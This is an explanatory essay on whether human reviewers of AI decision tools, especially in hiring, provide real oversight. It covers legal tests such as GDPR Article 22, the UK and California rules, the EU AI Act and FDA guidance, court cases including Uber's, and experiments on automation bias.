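Whichever company the law holds responsible, a person usually still confirms or changes the AI system's output. Critics object to relying on that person for two reasons. Some say that naming a reviewer lets an institution use a flawed tool and then blame an employee who had little control over it. Others say that a reviewer can make a good tool's decisions worse, so the law should not require one.

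### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame, even if they had limited control over what happened. That person protects the technology in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver, by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost the automatic protection against stalling. One pilot wrongly raised the nose. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators described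 failings in both the equipment and the crew, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover a badly designed handover, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed. Similarly, if a supplier's terms define a hiring score as merely assistive, a wrongful rejection always counts as the recruiter's mistake, however much the score contributed to it.

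The comparison has limits. Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, and the EU AI Act puts its duties on the employer, not the recruiter. She also expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the problem emerged slowly, and by the time the press reported it, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. Biased hiring scores also come to light slowly, so a recruiter is perhaps more likely to face discipline at work than to appear in the newspapers.

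### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore do harm by making a dubious tool look safe and shifting the blame from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

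In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to deploy such a system.

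Green also criticises *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. An employer that calls its hiring scores assistive has the same problem, because nobody would pay for a tool that never affected who got an interview.

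### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Lawmakers often require a human reviewer without saying what the reviewer is for, hoping to combine the strengths of people and machines. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The result can easily combine their weaknesses instead. For example, a hurried recruiter may add delay and personal bias to a rigid score without correcting it.

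The three law professors list nine jobs that a human in the loop might do. In the hiring example, they would look roughly like this:

- Correction: fixing wrong scores, allowing for unusual circumstances and countering bias.
- Resilience: halting the batch when the tool breaks down.
- Justification: giving the applicant reasons.
- Dignity: treating the applicant as a person and not as a set of data.
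- Accountability: being someone who can answer for the decision.
- Standing in: showing that the employer has done something about the risks, whether or not it works.
- Friction: slowing the process down.
- "Warm body": keeping the recruiter in work.
- Interface: helping applicants deal with the system.

A recruiter who reviews AI-generated scores must be able to change them if the job is to correct them, but only needs to understand them if the job is to explain them. A recruiter who is there just to take the blame, a "liability sponge", needs no power at all. Confirming scores in batches corrects almost nothing, but it gives the employer someone to blame and something to show a regulator, and lets it say truthfully that it has a human in the loop.

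Crootof and colleagues disagree about how far to trust AI and take no position on whether a given decision needs a person. They recommend that lawmakers state the person's job and then regulate the whole system, including the interface, training and workload, as safety regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors. They used the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act covers the tool's design and the deployer's staffing, but describes the purpose of oversight only broadly, as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

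### Humanwashing

Vague requirements are also easy to use in advertising. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies and commentators can use it to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks.

They also object to the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and sends instructions back to the machine. But a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" only gives you information, and usually expects you to do nothing. So a recruiter in the loop might control the rejections or only be told about them.

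Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human reviewer has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If there is no evident effect, they suspect humanwashing. An employer could ask a supplier how often reviewers change a score and how often those changes turn out to be right. It needs both figures because a reviewer who changes nothing may have an excellent tool or may not be reading the files. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, also warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

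Even people hired to check AI may stop checking. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Green's alternative

Green does not want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms. Under his proposal, a government agency would have to justify using a system at all, and prove that the planned oversight works, before it could start. The agency would go through these steps:

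1. Rule out unacceptable uses. Green puts police facial recognition here, however accurate the tool or careful the reviewer.
2. Decide how much discretion the decision needs. Applying a fixed rule needs little, while weighing conflicting aims in an unusual case needs a lot.
3. Test whether the tool is accurate and fair at this particular task, and open its code, training data and development to scrutiny. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.
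4. Choose who decides. A trustworthy tool can decide mostly or entirely alone if little discretion is needed. People should decide alone if the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the tool plays a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps.
5. Test people and the tool together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency may go ahead only if decisions improve and the reviewers can do the job it has given them.
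6. Publish the justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council already has to approve surveillance technology in this way.
7. Keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the tool more often for one racial group.

Green says leaders who adopt a flawed tool without the evidence should not be allowed to blame staff for failing at a task nobody should have expected of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly but much more briefly proposes that oversight rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

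The employer in the hiring example could run a cheap version of the fifth step by planting 50 applications with a missing page among the 9,000 rejections and counting how many the recruiter finds. If the recruiter finds only three, the employer can hardly call the review a safeguard. The test would not show whether the recruiter catches faults that nobody thought to plant, such as a penalty for foreign degrees.

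Green wrote mainly about governments, and the sixth step is hard to apply to private employers because they have no city council to approve their plans. The nearest equivalent, the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, rarely applies to private employers and doesn't require anyone's approval.

A more serious objection is that the old process never passed such a test either. Recruiters read CVs for decades without proving that their judgments were accurate or fair. If a tool would do better, every month the employer spends gathering evidence leaves applicants with the worse process.

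### The argument for dropping compulsory review

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, takes that objection much further. She argues that lawmakers have many ways to restrict AI but almost none to require it, even where tests show that automation is the safest or most consistent option. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he would prefer a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) similarly argues that company directors' oversight matters only while people remain at least competitive with machines, including at monitoring them.

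One argument against relying on a human reviewer is that review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a tool gets 50 out of 1,000 applicants wrong. A recruiter reverses 100 of its decisions, which corrects 20 mistakes but creates 80 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 110. If there are only two possible outcomes and every error is equally bad, review helps only when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. That becomes harder to achieve as the tool improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to find. Wilson and colleagues, who are critical of automation, cite a survey of over a hundred studies, which found that adding people to a stronger AI system made its performance worse overall.

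On this view, the law should replace compulsory review with performance tests before use, regular audits and a right of appeal. The recruiter could spend the same 75 hours properly reading a random 900 of the 9,000 rejections instead of glancing at all of them.

But someone has to define "outperforms". With a medical scan, later tests can often show whether the system or the doctor was right. An employer has no such test for the people it rejected, so its tool may outperform recruiters only at predicting what earlier recruiters would have chosen. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think it far too optimistic to assume that machines will make or improve decisions about people. Lobel's duty to deploy AI also goes well beyond current law, at least in England. *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that English negligence law does not require anyone to use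 an AI device or follow its results just because it performs better in tests.

Human reviewers sometimes correct far more errors than they introduce. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times out of ten, or roughly 570 good changes and 70 bad ones. But radiologists train for years to read scans themselves, and those in the study were not confirming the tool's results in batches.

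Appeals have weaknesses too. Green notes that they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know they can appeal or won't have the means to. A rejected job applicant who wins an appeal three months later may find that the job has been filled.

### What a person might still add

Some people would want a human to decide even if the human were less accurate than the AI. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument that human decisions protect dignity. In the strong version, having a person decide is itself a form of respect, and an automated decision reduces someone to their "data shadow". In the weak version, the human decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as listening to an explanation or letting someone contest the decision.

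Neither version offers much support for batch confirmation. A recruiter who never opens the file shows the applicant no more respect than leaving the decision to the software would. The weak version supports a hearing, which an appeal could provide, where the applicant can tell someone what the score missed and that person can act on it. Defenders of the strong version would answer that a machine has already judged the applicant before any appeal. That objection seems much more serious for dismissing an employee or refusing asylum than for a first sift of 10,000 applications.

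A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can adjust for that. A recruiter might know that a local factory closed, which explains why dozens of applicants have the same gap in their CVs. Green proposes building the missing fact into the tool or abandoning the tool. That works for common facts, but nobody can list every unusual circumstance in advance. To make such corrections, though, the reviewer needs relevant information that the tool lacks, and a recruiter who sees only the score and the CV it was based on often won't have any.

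Michigan's experience with MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, is evidence both for and against relying on human reviewers. MiDAS accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its fully automated findings wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but reviewers probably caught many errors, while still letting many false accusations through.

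When the reviewer was not in control, an employer can still name someone else who is answerable. This addresses the remaining worry that nobody will feel answerable without a named reviewer. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a useful test for this in 2018, when writing about autonomous weapons. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The recruiter often fails that test, and the manager who bought the tool, set the threshold and gave one recruiter 9,000 rejections to confirm is a much better candidate.

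### Where Green and Lobel part

Green and Lobel both want evidence of how well decisions turn out, and neither treats a person's presence as proof of safety. MiDAS would have failed both tests. Green even accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when a trustworthy tool applies a clear rule.

Green and Lobel differ most over decisions with no single agreed goal. A tool might predict better than a judge whether a defendant will be arrested again, but the judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty. Green would leave that decision to the judge unless research showed that the tool's score improved it. Someone who prioritized preventing crime could use Lobel's argument to demand that the judge follow the tool. Green also rejects some uses of these tools however well they perform, since more accurate facial recognition, for example, can make surveillance more effective.

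If the recruiter in the hiring example found only three of the 50 planted faults, Green would tell the employer to redesign the review and test it again, or go back to having people choose. Lobel's approach would instead require the employer to compare the tool alone with recruiters alone. If the tool clearly performed better, the employer should drop the review, although in the EU it would still need people to oversee the tool once the AI Act's duties apply. But the employer may be unable to show that the tool performed better, in which case Lobel's duty to automate would not arise.

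## What counts in law as a real review

Green and Lobel disagree about whether a human reviewer improves decisions. Courts and regulators often have to settle the simpler question of whether the person at the end of the process reviewed anything first. The answer can determine whether a job applicant may contest a rejection or whether an insurer may lawfully refuse to pay for treatment.

### Article 22 and token involvement

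Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in SCHUFA, limits solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, as rejecting a job application usually does. It allows them only when based on a contract, a law or explicit consent, and generally requires safeguards such as a right to contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision from the start.

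Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button, even though the word "solely", read literally, would allow it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. An organisation cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a system's profiles without influencing the result does not count as a reviewer.

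*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, explains that the relevant data can include facts the system never had. For example, an algorithm might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, while a reviewer may know that the worker was at the dentist. A reviewer who isn't free to look beyond the system's data may not be making a meaningful assessment, so the decision could still be solely automated. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

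Reviewers can also have formal authority but little freedom to use it. In one of the Dutch examples, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a real case from Poland, where employment advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories. Between 2014 and 2019, heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so effectively.

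The EU guidelines are more permissive about whether employers may automate at all. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 10,000 applications could try the same argument, but it would have to admit that software made the rejections and give applicants the required safeguards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making that argument easier. Its "Digital Omnibus", a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act, would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would keep the word "solely", so it would still matter what counts as human involvement. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In October, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described these decisions as restricted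 by Article 22. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The best-known court ruling on token review concerns drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had investigated and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than "purely symbolic". Uber had not spoken to the drivers first or explained how well qualified its staff were.

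So a procedure with two reviewers can fail to count as a real review if the company cannot show what the reviewers did. In a companion ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied Article 22 to scores that estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

In a different case, the Dutch authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and the information Uber gave those drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in driver deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations but appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling. Uber says it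 never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a report carried by Euronext.

Even a brief suspension costs a driver income before anyone looks at the case. A company may have good reasons to block a suspected fraudster within seconds, but it must then rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, because a review the next morning comes too late to count as human involvement in the suspension.

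### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, do not apply retroactively, and replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The main remaining restriction covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

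The statute does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations on the point. For now, most of the detail comes from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March. The reviewer must:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
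- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a real human review of every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. For example, a manager who checks an employee's clocking-in record before issuing a warning for lateness meets the standard. A bank fails it if it raises credit limits automatically and has someone look at a case only when the customer complains.

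The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a check made after the decision "human intervention", as opposed to "human involvement" in the original decision. Intervention is a safeguard for people who have already received a solely automated decision. The review must be able to change the result, but the original decision still counts as solely automated.

The ICO planned to finish the guidance in winter 2026. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The statutory definition is in force, but the guidance is unfinished, so the five criteria are only the regulator's draft interpretation of that definition.

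A UK employer could save a lot of staff time by admitting that the tool makes the decisions instead of reviewing them all. Giving each of 9,000 rejected applicants a five-minute review would take 750 hours. If the employer let the tool reject them, told them so, and 5% asked for a person to look again, 450 five-minute reviews would take under 38 hours. The employer would also have to let applicants make representations and contest the result. The time saved depends on few people asking, and some of those who don't ask will have been wrongly rejected.

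### California's definition

California's privacy regulator uses a shorter test in its rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules apply when a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision, such as one about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties that cover it.

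A business that cannot meet this test must notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request, and usually let them opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out for hiring decisions if its tool works for the intended purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Some California rules still apply to a hiring tool even when a person carefully reviews its output. Separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that only "facilitate" a human decision, so an employer cannot answer a discrimination claim just by showing that a recruiter read the file.

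### Leaving a rule and meeting a duty

A real human review takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the UK's version of it and California's privacy rules. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a system stays high-risk however well people oversee it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes oversight in which no decision takes effect without a person from oversight in which decisions go ahead unless a person steps in. Many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring the first kind. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under the AI Act is a form of the second, and that the person must be prepared and able to intervene well.

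When a recruiter confirms rejections in batches, no rejection goes out without their approval, but that alone doesn't make the review meaningful. A manager who watches the tool's error figures and can halt it may satisfy the AI Act, but has no part in most individual rejections.

An employer in the EU may therefore comply with the AI Act but breach Article 22 of the GDPR. A recruiter who reads a well-chosen 1,000 of the 9,000 rejected applications and confirms the other 8,000 rejections as a batch may be exercising good oversight under the AI Act. But under Article 22, those 8,000 people have probably received solely automated decisions, and the employer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify them.

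When a decision falls outside Article 22, the applicant loses the right to contest it under that article. That is reasonable if a recruiter really considered the application, but it gives the employer a reason to exaggerate how much the recruiter did.

The law is less clear when a reviewer looks at every case and nearly always agrees with the system. The SCHUFA ruling set no rate of agreement at which a score becomes the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's view at the time that decisions may be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them. The second condition matters because a reviewer should usually agree with an accurate tool. A recruiter who follows the score 98% of the time can still count as a real reviewer if they can explain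 their decisions.

### Software that a doctor can check

In US medicine, the possibility of review can keep software from being regulated as a medical device. Under a 2016 amendment to federal law, software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as published guidelines.
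3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

A program could qualify if it compares a patient's records with treatment guidelines, suggests a drug and shows the relevant passage. Software that marks suspected tumours on scans fails the first condition, even if it clearly shows how it reached its results.

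To meet the fourth condition, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to build it and how they tested it. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unusual patient data. The FDA does not expect a professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation properly in an emergency, so software for time-critical decisions will generally remain a device.

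The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options, because doctors seemed likely to follow a single answer. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible in such cases, since adding worse options would not help anyone, but it also removes a small prompt for the doctor to consider alternatives.

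Unlike the others, this test depends on what the software allows, so software can still qualify if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation. The doctor may be negligent, but the FDA's rule does not require anyone to check whether reviews happen. The test suits a supplier that can design a good explanation but cannot control its customers. Its weakness is that software can avoid the FDA's scrutiny because of a review that busy doctors may rarely carry out.

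### Who may deny health coverage

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers and health plans from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

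Under this law, the insurer cannot substitute safeguards for a real review. The requirement does not cover approvals, so a tool may approve treatment by itself. This makes sense for the patient, who is harmed far more by a wrongful denial than by a wrongful approval, although the insurer and those who pay its premiums bear the cost of wrongful approvals.

Legislators had a recent example of what can go wrong. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for routine procedures. The doctors were licensed and could presumably have reversed any denial, so they would have satisfied a rule that required only a qualified person with authority.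 The duty to consider the patient's own history is therefore the most important part of the California law.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Timing | Information | Competence | Authority | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines | Before the decision takes effect | All relevant data | Able to judge the case | To change the decision | The organisation must be able to show a real review |
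| UK Article 22A, with draft guidance | Before each decision applies | The data and factors behind the decision | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | A record of how the person was involved |
| California privacy rules | In time to make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Can interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | No set form of review record |
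| EU AI Act | During use, but not for every output | Enough to understand and interpret the system | Necessary competence and training | To override or stop the system | System logs, which usually need not show who checked |
| US clinical software rule | Enough time to review before acting | The basis for the recommendation | A health professional | The professional decides | The software's design and labelling |
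| California health-coverage law | Before care is denied, delayed or changed | The patient's history and circumstances, and the treating doctor's advice | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Only this person may deny | A named professional for each denial, and tools open to inspection |

The recruiter in the hiring example may do well in three of these columns. They confirm the rejections before the emails go out, may understand the scores, and may have full power to reverse a rejection. But they do not look at the information, and could not have done so while confirming 9,000 rejections in four hours.

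That is enough to fail the tests in the first three rows. In the EU, the rejections are very likely solely automated and unlawful unless an exception applies. The ICO reached the same conclusion about the manager who only glanced at "red" candidates, so in the UK the employer must either add the safeguards or change the process. In California, the employer would need to give applicants notice and access to information, even if the hiring exception meant it didn't have to offer an opt-out. The lack of time would also count against the employer under the AI Act.

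A doctor who handled insurance claims the same way would break California's health-coverage law. But a program that suggests treatments could remain outside device regulation even if a doctor accepted its suggestions in batches.

### When an agent takes many steps

These tests are easiest to apply when a tool produces one score from one application. An AI agent might read the CV, look up past employers, search for the applicant online, compare the results with the job description, write a summary and recommend a rejection. If this took 40 steps per applicant, 10,000 applications would involve 400,000 steps. Spending five seconds checking each step would take about 556 hours.

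Checking only the conclusion is risky because mistakes build up across steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, about a third of 40-step assessments would contain at least one error. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, an early look at agents, warns that one false statement can spread through an agent's tools and memory or to other agents. For example, a misread date may lead the final assessment to state without qualification that an employee is unreliable.

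*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that reviewing only overall patterns would catch some harms too late. It proposes that the person in charge set rules, limits and escalation conditions beforehand, then inspect the logs and improve the rules. In the hiring example, the employer could forbid the agent to search social media, require it to pass unreadable files to a recruiter, and block it from sending rejections.

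This should prevent many errors, but it would not by itself satisfy Article 22 or the UK test. Baum and Laux point out that rules set in advance and inspections afterwards influence the process as a whole, but cannot change an individual decision as intervening at the time can. The ICO likewise does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions. Someone would still have to review each applicant's assessment before it took effect.

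That person needs the finished assessment, the original application, and a link from each important claim to the passage or web page behind it, but not all 40 steps. They also need to know what the agent left out or could not read. A summary by the same agent is a poor substitute, since it may repeat the mistake. Above all, the agent has to stop before the rejection goes out. Many agents can already be set to ask permission for certain actions, such as purchases above a limit, and an employer could apply the same control to rejections.

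Regulators have not settled how much of an agent's work a reviewer must see. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO has asked companies about agent security, logging and who counts as the controller, and will use the answers for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

### What a record can prove

Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. An employer could have the same problem even with a complete log. For example, an entry showing that "user 12" confirmed a rejection at 14:02 proves that someone clicked, but not that they had opened the application or could have reversed the result.

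*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log nobody can alter may still lack the information needed to settle the legal question. To show that a person could have intervened, a record must establish what authority they held at that moment and how long they had to use it. Janssen derives this from what each finding logically depends on, and has planned an experiment with three panels of experts but not yet reported results. The argument is persuasive even without those results because nobody can determine, for example, a recruiter's permissions from a log that didn't record them.

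For each rejection, a useful record would include:

- what the recruiter had on screen, and which documents they opened;
- when they opened the file, when they decided and when the rejection took effect;
- whether they could reverse the result at that time without anyone's permission;
- any information they considered beyond the score; and
- their decision, with a short reason that refers to the application.

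Even this record could mislead, because a recruiter can open a file without reading it or have a language model write the reasons. Records are therefore better at disproving a review than proving one. A log of 9,000 confirmations in four hours rules out a real review, but a log showing each file open for five minutes doesn't prove that one took place. An employer could strengthen its evidence by picking ten rejections a week and asking the recruiter to explain them from the applications alone, with the scores hidden. Occasional reversals with good reasons would also help, as would notes of a call to an applicant about a gap in their CV.

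The employer must also keep the records long enough for someone to use them. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, while the AI Act's minimum for system logs is six months.

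## How well reviewers catch errors

A log may show that a recruiter opened a file, spent five minutes on it and could have reversed the score, but not whether the recruiter would have noticed if the score was wrong. Researchers test this by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they correct. Reviewers miss many of the errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. They also overturn some output that was right.

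### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a tool sorts applicants into "reject" and "advance". Let e be the share of its outputs that are wrong, c the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In a yes-or-no task like this, review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Take 10,000 applicants, with e at 5% and f at 2%. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any real tool. The tool gets 500 applicants wrong and 9,500 right, and the recruiter wrongly overturns 190 of the 9,500. The result then depends on c:

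| Share of wrong outputs corrected (c) | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 38% | 190 | 190 | 500 |
| 60% | 300 | 190 | 390 |

A recruiter who corrects fewer than 38% of the tool's errors makes the results worse. One who confirms everything in batches changes none of the results, so all 500 errors remain.

There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so if f rises by one percentage point, c has to rise by 19 points to make up for it. If a better tool brought e down to 2%, the same recruiter would add 196 errors and have only 200 to find, so they would need to catch 98% of them to break even.

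The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the recruiter reviews only rejections, they fix an error by giving a deserving applicant an interview and add one by interviewing someone who should have been rejected. An employer could reasonably accept two unnecessary interviews for every wrongful rejection it corrects.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 kinds of job. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers included a fifth, clearly unqualified candidate to check that participants were paying attention.

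Participants first chose without AI, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. These are their estimates for the well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
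| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured White candidates at almost the same rate as the AI. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices when the bias was severe. Participants came from an online panel, so professional recruiters might do better, although hiring experience made no significant difference in the study.

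Because the candidates were similarly qualified, participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone worse. They might have resisted more if it had passed over someone with a much stronger CV. The similarity also shows why reviewing files one at a time is a poor way to catch bias. If a reviewer picks two White candidates and one Black candidate, nobody could fault that choice from the CVs, and the bias becomes visible only when someone counts hundreds of choices.

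*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

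One group of professionals decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The group without AI somewhat favoured women. The group with the fair AI did not show that preference, and the group with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

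But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, even if it was the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice is good.

The participants in Washington followed the AI's advice closely, while the European professionals barely followed it. This may be because the Europeans had money at stake and compared six characteristics in a short table, whereas the Washington participants had four minutes to read five CVs. In both experiments, biased advice still shifted people's choices toward the bias, so an employer can't assume that recruiters who often disagree with a tool are protecting applicants from its bias.

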